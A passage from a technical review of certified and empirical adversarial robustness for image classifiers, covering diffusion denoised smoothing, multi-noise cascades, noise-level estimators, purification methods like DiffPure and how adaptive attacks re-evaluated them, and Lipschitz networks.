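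The fine-tuned ResNet-110 in the second row beats the 36.4% that Carlini and colleagues reported at radius 1.0 for a fine-tuned Wide-ResNet, a stronger network tested on the full test set. Something in the set-up or the choice of 500 images favours the newer figures, so the gain of 3.8 points over random noise is better evidence than the 46.6% figure.

On ImageNet, the classifier was a version of BEiT with 87 million parameters, less than a third as many as the classifier Carlini and colleagues used. Adversarial noise raised certified accuracy from 62% to 74% at radius 0.5, from 40% to 56% at 1.5, and from 13% to 29% at 3.0. Random noise reached 68%, 49% and 22% at the same radii. The test covered only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of up to five points. Adversarial noise did better than random noise at all six radii reported, but these results are not independent because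 they all come from the same images.

On MNIST, a single step of adversarial noise beat random noise at every radius, by 0.6 to 1.6 points, but the new method beat every method without a denoiser only at the largest radius, 1.25. There, its best version certified 92.0%, compared with 89.8% for random noise and 88.3% for SmoothMix, the best method without a denoiser. At radius 0.25, SmoothMix and other methods without a denoiser reached 99%, while the new method stayed near 95%. Putting a diffusion model in front of a classifier that already handles noisy digits seems to lower certified accuracy by a few points that fine-tuning does not recover.

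Certifying adapters are a lighter form of retraining. They are small modules added to a pretrained network, whose own weights stay fixed. The owner can store one copy of the large network and a separate set of modules for each noise level. Because the modules are trained on noisy images, the classifier as a whole is no longer undefended.

### Several noise levels in one certificate

Researchers usually certify at noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, then report the best of the three certified accuracies at each radius. Each figure is valid, but no single classifier achieves them all, so a defender has to choose a noise level. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), Jeong and Shin point out that the combined curve assumes knowledge of the right noise level, which a deployed system does not have. They therefore built one classifier from several noise levels.

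The "cascade" starts with the strongest noise and returns any label that wins more than half of the votes. Otherwise it repeats the test at the next lower noise level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority. Images that have a majority label under heavy noise get a large certified radius, and others can still get a label at a lower level. Diffusion models suit this scheme because one network can remove noise at every level.

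The certificate has to cover the levels that failed to reach a majority as well as the level that returned the label. Otherwise an attacker could push an earlier level into a majority for a wrong label, and the cascade would stop there. Suppose the cascade returns label c at level σ_k, where c has probability p. For each stronger level σ_j and each other label b, let p_j,b be an upper bound on the probability of b. The certified radius is the smallest of

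σ_k Φ⁻¹(p) and all the values σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − p_j,b)

The second expression is the distance an attacker would need to move the input to give b half of the votes at level σ_j. If c won a majority at an earlier level, the cascade would still return the same label.

For example, suppose that at σ = 1.0 no label has a majority and the strongest wrong label has 30% of the votes. An attacker needs a change of length 0.52 to bring that label to half. At σ = 0.5 the strongest wrong label has 20%, so the attacker needs a change of length 0.42. At σ = 0.25 the right label wins with 95%, and bringing it down to half takes a change of length 0.41. The certified radius is the smallest of these lengths, 0.41. If the strongest wrong label had 45% at σ = 1.0, the radius would drop to 0.13, even though the right label would still win with 95% at σ = 0.25.

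### Fine-tuning the diffusion model for a fixed classifier

The cascade works well if the classifier's votes scatter across labels at noise levels where it cannot identify the object, but fails if most of those votes go to one wrong label. Jeong and Shin attribute such confident errors partly to the diffusion model, which may complete a noisy picture with whatever usually appears against the same background. They fine-tuned the diffusion model to give consistent results when the original object is recoverable and varied results when it is not. The classifier stays fixed, although training needs its gradients and the correct labels of the training images.

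Their objective adds two terms to the usual denoising loss.

- Brier loss: the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities for the denoised image and the correct answer, which has probability 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The program applies it when the label is right or when no class has a probability above one half.
- Anti-consistency loss: a penalty for confident errors. The program draws two noisy copies of the same image. If both receive the same wrong label, it leaves the first prediction alone and pushes the second towards equal probabilities for all classes.

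The Brier loss excludes confident mistakes because the denoised image in those cases may be a realistic picture of another class. Training the denoiser to turn every such picture into the right class would require information that the noise has removed. The Brier loss worked better than the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps decreasing as the network pushes a probability closer to 1.

The classifier was a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, an image-text method, and fine-tuned on each dataset. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.1%. The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies per image.

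| Denoiser | Noise levels | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 89.5 | 59.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | 0.5 | 75.3 | 50.6 | 31.0 | 14.3 |
| Original | 1.0 | 48.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | 11.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.5 | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.0 | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.25 and 0.5 | 85.1 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 14.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 |

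The two-level cascade is the clearest success. Compared with σ = 0.5 alone, it is 10 points more accurate on unattacked images and loses almost no certified accuracy at any radius. Adding σ = 1.0 as a third level improves on σ = 1.0 alone, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 13 points lower than with two levels. The cascade accepts the first majority it finds, even a narrow one. An image whose top class gets 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0 receives a radius of 0.13, although at σ = 0.25 that class might have had 99.9% of the votes, for a radius of 0.77.

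The cascade also makes more confident errors, in which a wrong label gets a majority. At σ = 1.0 alone, 7.6% of the test images had confident errors, and another 43.8% were misclassified without a majority for any label. The cascade reduced the latter to 5.0% but raised confident errors to 14.5%, because a wrong label can get a majority at each extra level. The anti-consistency loss lowered confident errors to 11.4%, while the Brier loss, which gives larger radii, raised them to 16.8%.

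At a single noise level of 0.5, fine-tuning the diffusion model raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.6% to 53.3%, while fine-tuning the classifier raised it to 52.7%. Doing both raised it to 53.5%, so the two methods mostly correct the same mismatch. A defender who can't modify the classifier can get nearly all of this gain by fine-tuning the diffusion model, provided that the classifier's gradients are available.

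A shared denoiser also keeps predictions consistent across noise levels. Jeong and Shin built cascades from classifiers trained separately on noisy images at each level. Results for plain training on noisy images fell from 87.0% at σ = 0.25 alone to 70.7% in a cascade, while those for the original diffusion model fell from 89.5% to 80.5%.

On ImageNet, the complete method raised accuracy on unattacked images from 30.6% with σ = 1.0 alone to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%. The starting figures were low compared with the 60.0% and 29.5% that Carlini and colleagues had reached with BEiT at the same noise level without any adaptation.

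### Choosing the noise level for each image

The best noise level differs between images, and the cascade does not search for it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, December 2025) trains a second model, the variance estimator, to predict it. The estimator chooses from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the classifier then votes at the chosen level.

When the noise level varies between images, the certificate is valid only where the estimator's choice of noise level stays constant. Suppose the estimator picks 0.25 for an image and the right label gets 99% of the votes, which would normally certify a radius of 0.58. If a change of length 0.1 makes the estimator switch to 1.0, the attacked image is classified by a different vote, which a wrong label may win. The radius of 0.58 doesn't cover that vote because it was computed for a noise level of 0.25.

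Sun, Mao and Vechev therefore smooth the estimator too. They run it on many noisy copies of the image, take a vote on the noise level, and compute a certified radius R_σ in the usual way. The classifier's vote gives a second radius, R_c. Within R_σ, an attacker cannot change the noise level, so the system behaves exactly like a smoothed classifier with the noise level fixed at that value. Such a classifier keeps the same label within R_c, so the final radius is the smaller of the two.

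If the estimator uses noise of level 1.0 and 80% of its votes go to the chosen level, R_σ is 0.84 and the final radius in the example remains 0.58. If only 60% do, R_σ and the final radius are both 0.25. The estimator's noise must be at least as strong as the strongest level on the list, or its sampling ceiling would limit the result. Each of the two certificates may fail with probability 0.0005, so the total failure probability is at most the usual 0.001, even if the failures are related. The team also checked its theorems with Lean, a proof assistant.

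Earlier methods kept the noise level constant in other ways. Some stored a region around each test image and reused that image's noise level for later images inside the region, so the answer for an image could depend on which images came before it. Others limited how quickly the noise level could vary, so it could adapt only a little.

To train the estimator, the program certifies each training image at every candidate level, using only 100 noisy copies. It turns the radii into target probabilities proportional to e^radius. If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a target of 0.71. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the targets are nearly equal, because a wrong choice would reduce the radius only slightly. Another loss term makes the estimator's predictions agree across noisy copies, which enlarges R_σ. The estimator is a ResNet that receives images denoised by the same diffusion model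 the classifier uses.

The basic version leaves the classifier unchanged and trains only the estimator. A second version then fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images at the levels the estimator selects. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The first two rows use one fixed noise level and an undefended BEiT classifier.

| System | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
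|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed level 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Estimator, undefended classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Estimator, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

Sun, Mao and Vechev report relative gains over the cascade of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, their system is 8 points behind. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains at radii 0.5 and 0.75 are 15.6% and 20.0%, or about 6 points each, and the system leads by smaller amounts at larger radii. It labels 70.5% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 76.5% for the cascade.

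Fixed noise levels are stronger baselines. On ImageNet, an undefended classifier at σ = 0.5 beats both versions of the new system at every radius up to 1.5, and at σ = 1.0 it beats them at radius 2.0. The same happens on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 49.5% with no adaptation and 45.3% for the estimator with a fine-tuned classifier. The estimator gives one system that covers both small and large radii, which neither fixed level does, but at almost every radius one of the fixed levels has higher certified accuracy. If the estimator always picked the best level with a large enough R_σ, it could never lose to a fixed one, so its losses come from wrong choices and from choices it cannot certify to a large enough radius. These failures are unsurprising because the model has to judge images under the heaviest noise.

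The extra computation is modest. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies took 22.6 seconds, 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for a fixed noise level. The cascade took 20.2 seconds on average, but 42.2 seconds for images that needed all three levels.

The estimator can also route images to different classifiers, since the theorem does not require the same one at every noise level. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Sun, Mao and Vechev combined a denoising system specialised for σ = 0.25 with a classifier from 2025 that they regard as the best at large radii. Better specialised models improved the combined result without any change to the method.

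### Replacing the denoiser and the classifier with one network

The Robust Representation Consistency Model (rRCM), the fast single network by Lei and colleagues mentioned earlier, departs furthest from the original idea. Its training uses the noise schedule of a diffusion model, but it contains no denoiser.

The idea comes from deterministic sampling from a diffusion model, in which each noisy image follows a fixed path to one clean image and the paths never cross. If a network gave every point on a path the same internal representation, a simple classifier applied to that representation could label both a noisy image and the clean image at the end of its path.

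The training program approximates neighbouring points on a path by adding the same noise draw ε to a clean image x at two adjacent noise levels, which gives x + t₁ε and x + t₂ε. This avoids running a diffusion model, but the lines from different clean images do cross, because the same noisy image can come from several originals.

The program then compares representations within a batch of images. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between the representation of image i at the higher noise level and image j at the lower one. The loss for image i is

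−log( exp(s_ii/0.2) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/0.2) )

This stage uses no labels. Its first loss is small when the two noisy versions of an image resemble each other more than they resemble other images. A second loss of the same form compares two altered versions of a clean image, such as different crops. Without this second loss, the network tended to learn trivial representations.

The second stage trains the network with labels, separately for each noise level, and the method uses no pretrained classifier. The loss rewards correct labels, agreement between two noisy copies of the same image, and confident predictions. Training a vision transformer this way was difficult from scratch but went smoothly after the first stage.

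Lei and colleagues claim an average gain of 5.3 points on ImageNet over their own re-run of diffusion denoised smoothing, and an 85-fold reduction in inference computation. The 5.3 figure does not match their published results. Averaged over the six radii from 0 to 2.5, the gain is 3.7 points for the standard network with 10,000 noisy copies, 4.3 with 100,000, and 7.5 for the deeper network.

The 85-fold speedup matches an average over three baselines. The standard network takes 6 seconds per image, which is 39 times faster than one-shot denoising, 47 times faster than DiffSmooth with five local copies, and 171 times faster than DensePure without its inner vote. These speedups average about 86. The accuracy claim refers to one-shot denoising, so the speedup over that same method is 39-fold.

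On CIFAR-10, the network reached a certified accuracy of 73.4% at radius 0.25, 61.4% at 0.5 and 39.2% at 1.0, compared with 69.9%, 55.0% and 37.4% for the re-run of diffusion denoised smoothing. Certification took 16 seconds instead of 52. The gain is largest at small radii on CIFAR-10 and at large radii on ImageNet, which suggests that it depends as much on the networks compared as on the training method.

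### The highest certified accuracies

Certified accuracies can be compared only if they were measured under the same protocol. The usual protocol certifies against ℓ2 changes, uses Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel value, counts at least 10,000 real votes per image, allows a failure probability of 0.1%, and reports the accuracy at the best noise level for each radius. Among the methods described so far, these have the highest certified accuracies on full-size ImageNet, in per cent.

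| Method | Classifier trained on | Test images | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | clean images | 500 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| DiffSmooth with BEiT | noisy images | 500 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial noise fine-tuning | denoised images | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

DensePure, from 2022, still has the best-supported results. A May 2026 comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* also ranks it first at radii 1.0 and 2.0, though a newer or less well-known result could exceed it. With only 100 test images, the difference between DensePure and the fine-tuned classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues is not statistically significant at any radius in the table. The fine-tuned classifier needs far less computation, so a test on more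 images would be worthwhile.

On CIFAR-10, the noised diffusion classifier APNDC leads with 82.2% at radius 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5. At 0.75, its 54.5% nearly ties with the 54.6% of adversarial noise fine-tuning. Fine-tuning leads at 1.0 with 46.6%, though there are doubts about its baseline. The best figures with an undefended classifier at these four radii are 76.7%, from one-shot denoising, and 64.6%, 50.4% and 37.4%, all from DensePure. Undefended classifiers are therefore clearly behind on CIFAR-10, although they are at the top on ImageNet.

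Some papers from 2026 report much higher numbers that do not belong in the same ranking. The May 2026 paper reports 84.5% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 and 78.2% at 0.5. Its certificate requires an upper limit on how far a small change to the image can move the network's internal representation. The experiments use CLEVER to estimate this limit from sampled gradients, which does not prove it, so the radius is too large if the estimate is too low.

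*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 81.1% at radius 0.5 and 75.2% at radius 1.0. It uses a ResNet-110 trained only on clean images, with no denoiser, and certification takes 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8. It also lists 78.4% and 74.0% for UCAN, a 2025 method with asymmetric noise, which again departs from the usual protocol.

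Lin and colleagues save time by not running the network on noisy copies. They treat the network as linear around the clean image, calculate how Gaussian noise would spread its outputs under that assumption, fit a simple distribution over class probabilities, and draw the votes from it. The confidence bound covers the error from drawing a finite number of votes, but not the difference between these votes and the network's real ones.

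That difference is large. At the noise level of 0.5 that Lin and colleagues used, a radius of 1.0 requires the right label to get more than 97.7% of the votes, and the fitted distribution gives it that share for three quarters of the images. When they ran ordinary randomized smoothing at the same noise level on a network trained on clean images, it certified the right label for only 8.4% of images at radius zero. The smoothing theorem applies to the real vote, so the calculated radii are not certificates for the smoothed classifier.

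## Certified robustness, robustness under attack, and what each covers

Researchers call a classifier "more robust" based on two kinds of evidence. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under the attacks tried so far is an upper bound, as in the earlier comparison of XHAT and ABS on handwritten digits. The true figure lies between the two if both are measured on the same system and images, with the same limit on the attacker. Work on diffusion models rarely meets these conditions. Many groups leave out the vote that randomized smoothing needs, attack the remaining pipeline, and report accuracies for changes larger than most certificates cover.

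### Purification

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, the best-known pipeline of this kind, in 2022. The general approach is called purification. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the input, runs a pretrained diffusion model's reverse process to get a clean-looking image, and classifies that image with an undefended classifier. The noise should drown out the attacker's change, and the diffusion model then restores the picture. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffPure and the diffusion denoised smoothing of Carlini and colleagues as one framework that two groups introduced concurrently. However, DiffPure takes many small denoising steps, while diffusion denoised smoothing takes one. DiffPure also labels a single result instead of voting over thousands, so it provides no estimate of p_A and no certified radius.

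Tests of purification usually limit the largest change to any one pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) instead of the ℓ2 length of the whole change. The standard limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, or eight and four brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

The smoothing theorem covers any procedure that receives only a noisy copy of the input, so it also limits how fast DiffPure's chance of a correct label can fall as the input changes. This limit is useless at these attack sizes. A common setting on CIFAR-10 starts from timestep 100 of 1,000, which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.17 under the standard linear noise schedule. A change of 8/255 in every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, ten times σ. At that distance the guaranteed probability of a correct label is practically zero, even for an image that DiffPure almost always labels correctly, so any claim of robustness there depends on the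 results of tested attacks.

### Why purifiers are hard to attack properly

A fair test needs an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in small steps that increase the classifier's loss, while keeping the total change within the limit. Against a purifier, each PGD step requires the gradient through the classifier and every denoising step. Ordinary software stores the intermediate results, so memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tried this on an energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps, but the graphics card ran out of memory beyond 150.

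Earlier testers therefore used approximate gradients. One method, BPDA, computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient without storing the chain. An attack that follows a poor gradient often fails, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

Du and colleagues compute the exact gradient by checkpointing. Their program stores only the image and noise from each step outside the graphics card, then recomputes one step at a time during the backward pass. Graphics memory use stays constant, and the running time about doubles.

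Randomness causes a separate problem. DiffPure draws fresh noise on every run, so the attacker computes the gradient on a different run from the one that labels the image. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over several runs. The tester must also decide how to score a defence whose answer varies. When Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and scored each with a single purification, accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%. When they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications, the three accuracies were between 55% and 58%.

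Careless scoring can also make a purifier look too weak. If the tester stops at the first run in which the classifier errs, a chance failure counts as a successful attack. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on purification, reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues repeated the test in DiffAttack's pipeline, scored the saved images over 50 purifications, and got 61.57%.

### How the estimates for DiffPure fell

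Nie and colleagues first reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with changes of up to 8/255. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites two later, much lower estimates: 46.84% from PGD with full gradients and EOT, and 45.83% from Li and colleagues.

A re-evaluation by Du and colleagues in May 2026 found even lower accuracy under attack. They used 510 CIFAR-10 images, a Wide-ResNet classifier, 100 attack steps and 20 runs per gradient. The table shows the accuracy for the continuous-time diffusion model that DiffPure uses, at the same limit of 8/255.

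| Gradient used by the attack | Purifications averaged in scoring | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Purifier treated as unchanged input (BPDA) | 50 | 86.1% |
| Adjoint approximation | as first published | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack, re-scored | 50 | 61.6% |
| Exact, PGD | 1 | 43.5% |
| Exact, PGD | 50 | 41.8% |

A variant of PGD with adaptive step sizes gave 42.75% instead of 41.8%, a difference well within the sampling error of about two points. The first and last rows differ by 44 points, although the defence and the images are the same. A purifier built on a discrete-time diffusion model did worse, at 35.5%.

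Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255. They measured 22% accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with the 40.93% first reported, and 34% with a wider network, compared with 44.39%. They tested only 100 images, so each of their figures has a standard error of four or five points. The drop for the ResNet-50 is too large to be chance, but the drop for the wider network is less certain.

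Purification still helps, since an undefended classifier typically gets close to 0% at the same limits. But its measured accuracy fell from 71% to 42% as testing improved, and it may fall further.

The first results reported for new purifiers deserve the same caution. In January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues claimed 44.23% accuracy for their purifier on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous best. It uses much more noise than DiffPure, with a correction that keeps the result near the original image. It needs only 29 denoising steps, which makes computing exact gradients practical. Labeling an image takes 1.08 seconds on an H100 graphics card, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for the strongest earlier purifier. They say the method does not rely on obscuring gradients. They also conjecture that the extra noise helps by disrupting attacks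 that depend on estimates from the diffusion model, but a better attack might remove that benefit.

### How much of the effect is randomness?

Liu and Wei isolated the effect of randomness by fixing the purifier's noise. They let the attacker compute gradients with the same random draws that the test would use, so the attack targeted the exact function that labelled the image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. When the test used fresh noise, averaging gradients by EOT had lowered it only to 59.3%. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5% with the BPDA shortcut. BPDA gradients are poor, so 29.5% may still be too high. They also cite an estimate of 16.8% on CIFAR-10 from another group that controlled the randomness.

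Each draw of noise gives a different function with its own most damaging direction, and these directions have little in common. Attacks computed for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging gradients over draws, as EOT does, raised the correlation with the best attack to only 0.17, so the direction EOT finds is still mostly wrong.

Liu and Wei call the robustness that remains with fixed noise genuine, and attribute the other 48 points on CIFAR-10 to masked gradients. Whether this division is right depends on what the attacker can know. If a service draws fresh, secret noise for each query, the attacker can't see the draws, so 23.7% is too pessimistic a forecast. Randomized smoothing also relies on secret noise when it takes a finite vote, because its theorem concerns the average over all noise, and an attacker who knew the sampled noise in advance could choose a change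 to suit it. Secret noise still gives a single-run purifier limited protection against an attacker who can try again. If the purifier mislabels an altered image in one run out of ten, an attacker who submits the image seven times has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong label.

In the same experiments, purification moved attacked images further from the originals, which contradicts the usual explanation that it works by moving them back. On CIFAR-10, their average ℓ2 distance from the clean images rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification. Most of that movement comes from the purifier's own noise, whose effect on the output was about 170 times as large as that of small changes in the input.

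With the noise fixed, purification shrank a cloud of slightly altered images from radius 1.00 to 0.24, although the cloud's centre moved. The attacker's change shrinks too, and may then be too small to cross the classifier's boundary. Adding more noise increased both shrinkage and robustness. Accuracy with fixed noise was 8.6% at timestep 50, 23.7% at 100 and 35.3% at 150. Purification and randomized smoothing therefore share a limitation, because protecting against larger changes requires noise that also hides the picture.

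### Heavy noise on other tasks

Belousov and colleagues also measured this loss beyond classification, again applying one-shot denoising to unattacked photographs before passing them to DINOv2. With heavy noise and the smallest DINOv2, the overlap between predicted and true object outlines fell from 79.3% to 61.3%, and the score for finding pictures of the same building fell from 84.5% to 62.0%. They report losses of 14% to 33% across classification, outlining and retrieval, though the largest relative loss in their main results for these tasks is about 27%. The loss was greatest in depth estimation, where the average error for the largest DINOv2 rose from 0.42 to 0.66, or 57%.

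A classifier can often recognise a boat from a blurry average, but estimating depth requires detail that the noise destroyed. A larger network didn't reduce the relative loss by much.

Faint noise preserved performance but gave poor protection. One of the three attacks, though not adapted to the denoiser, cut classification accuracy to 2.2% with changes of up to 3/255. Belousov and colleagues also devised an attack that takes the denoiser into account, and it could get past the defence when the noise was low. Every attack they tried failed against heavy noise, but this may partly reflect weak attacks, because they used a single random denoising per step, without averaging. Attacks on the denoiser cannot break a certificate, but their system had no certificate because it took no vote.

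### What an ℓ2 certificate covers

A certificate covers every change shorter than its radius, including changes nobody has thought of. How large such a change looks depends on how the attacker spreads it. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 2.3/255. Spread over a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, it alters each value by 0.33/255, a third of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record.

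Dividing by √d, where d is the number of pixel values, converts an ℓ2 radius to a limit on the change per value. This is because a change of at most s per value has an ℓ2 length of at most s√d, and reaches that length when every value changes by s. A theorem by Cullen and colleagues extends this to other norms. The table shows the conversion for the usual attack limits.

| Images | Limit per value | ℓ2 radius needed to cover it |
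|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 0.33/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 1/255 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

On CIFAR-10, a certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover the standard purification test, and the fine-tuned cascade of Jeong and Shin certified only 16.2% of images even at 1.5. On ImageNet, the radius would have to be 6.1, beyond the sampling ceiling of 3.8 at σ = 1.0. ℓ2 certificates of practical size therefore cannot confirm or refute the accuracies reported for purifiers at these attack limits. Real attacks can be shorter than these radii, but those of Liu and Wei on CIFAR-10 still averaged about 1.1.

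Tested and certified accuracy can be compared more closely when the attacker has an ℓ2 limit. On CIFAR-10, with changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.5, Du and colleagues measured 77.65% accuracy under attack for DiffPure with a Wide-ResNet, averaged over 50 purifications. One-shot denoising with an undefended Wide-ResNet had a certified accuracy of 55.7% at the same radius. The two systems use different amounts of noise and different numbers of steps, so the figures are not upper and lower bounds on the same quantity. The gap still suggests how much tested and proven robustness can differ for similar pipelines at this radius.

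Some harmless-looking changes lie outside any useful ℓ2 radius. Shifting a photograph by one pixel or rotating it slightly can produce a large ℓ2 distance, although a person sees the same picture. The threat model also excludes attackers who tamper with the training data or copy the model.

### Does certification imply security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that it does not yet. Their central objection is that a deployed system can't check whether the label it certifies is correct, as someone testing on a benchmark can. The certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest possible adversarial example, but the two are the same only if the input is clean and its label is correct. An input that an attacker has already altered may therefore receive a certificate for the wrong label.

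They also argue that certificates can help an attacker. A published radius marks out a region that contains no successful change, so the attacker can search outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry about the word "guarantee", because an operator who believes that a model is certified against adversarial examples may drop other protections, which would result in "security theater". They add that researchers test on a few standard datasets, seldom compare how much computation different kinds of certificate require, and have produced little code fit for deployment.

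Defenders of smoothing have a good answer to the central objection when the attacker's limit is known. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most 0.5, and the system receives an input with a certified radius of 0.6. The original image lies within 0.6 of that input, so it has the same label. If that label is wrong, the attack did not cause the error. A certificate cannot show whether someone tampered with an image, but it can show that tampering within the limit did not change the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant when the attacker's limit lies within the certified radius.

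The answer fails when nobody can justify the limit. As the table of conversions shows, a change of 8/255 per value has more than three times the length that a radius of 0.5 covers, yet it is hard to see on a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who only wants to escape notice has no reason to stay within the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues also note that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible changes.

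They consider two other replies. The first is that any certified improvement raises security, even if it leaves gaps. They agree, but expect false confidence to outweigh the benefit. The second is that smoothing is basic research for technical readers, who understand its limits, and that ease of use can come later. They respond that people without that background will eventually rely on the results. Both disputes depend on how organisations behave, which the paper does not measure. The worry about leaked radii is easier to deal with, since a service can return a label without its radius. However, an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the radius anyway.

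### Certificates without sampling

Some objections to randomized smoothing concern its random votes, which networks with a known Lipschitz bound don't need. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If the sign of a K-Lipschitz score f(x) decides between two classes, the label cannot change within a distance |f(x)|/K of x. With K = 1 and a score of 0.6, the certified radius is 0.6. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii calculated against each rival class.

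*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built from Lipschitz layers, points out that smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast Φ⁻¹ of each vote share can change. But smoothing has to estimate the vote shares by sampling, whereas a network built from Lipschitz layers gives its certificate in one evaluation, with no failure probability.

It is hard to keep K small without badly weakening the network. The bound for a whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers, which is usually far too large to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build their network from operations that never increase distances. Multiplication by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the data and preserves every length. Shifting some features by one position mixes information from neighbouring parts of the image, also without changing lengths. Taking absolute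 values supplies the nonlinearity. They train the orthogonal matrices with a fast approximation and restore exact orthogonality, up to rounding, once per pass through the data.

This let them train networks with one and two billion parameters, while the earlier Lipschitz networks in their ImageNet comparison had fewer than 100 million. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose to 22.4%, from 14.2% for the best of those earlier networks. That is a large advance for deterministic certificates, but smoothing certifies much higher accuracy. At the same radius, plain training on noisy images reached 37% in 2019, and DensePure reached 67.0%. On unattacked images, LipNeXt's accuracy is 41.0%, compared with 77.1% for one-shot denoising with BEiT at σ = 0.5.

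On CIFAR-10, the comparison is closer at small radii. With extra training images generated by a diffusion model, LipNeXt labelled 92.7% of unattacked images correctly and had certified accuracies of 81.7% at radius 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. One-shot denoising with an undefended vision transformer correctly labelled fewer unattacked images, 88.1%, but had a certified accuracy of 63.0% at radius 0.5.

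Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate from smoothing unacceptable where security is critical, and say that lowering it would take many more noisy copies. The second claim is overstated. When 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label at σ = 0.5, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the certified radius by less than 1%, with no extra copies. The reduction is greater near the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, which falls from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

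Their other objection, the amount of computing required, is harder to answer. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics card, even without a diffusion model. One-shot denoising would need about 7,800 hours at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, even with a tenth as many copies. LipNeXt needs one evaluation per image, but its training takes a lot of computing. The largest network takes 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet, normalised to eight H100 cards. LipNeXt also has to replace the existing classifier, whereas denoised smoothing can keep it.

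### Keeping only valid noisy images

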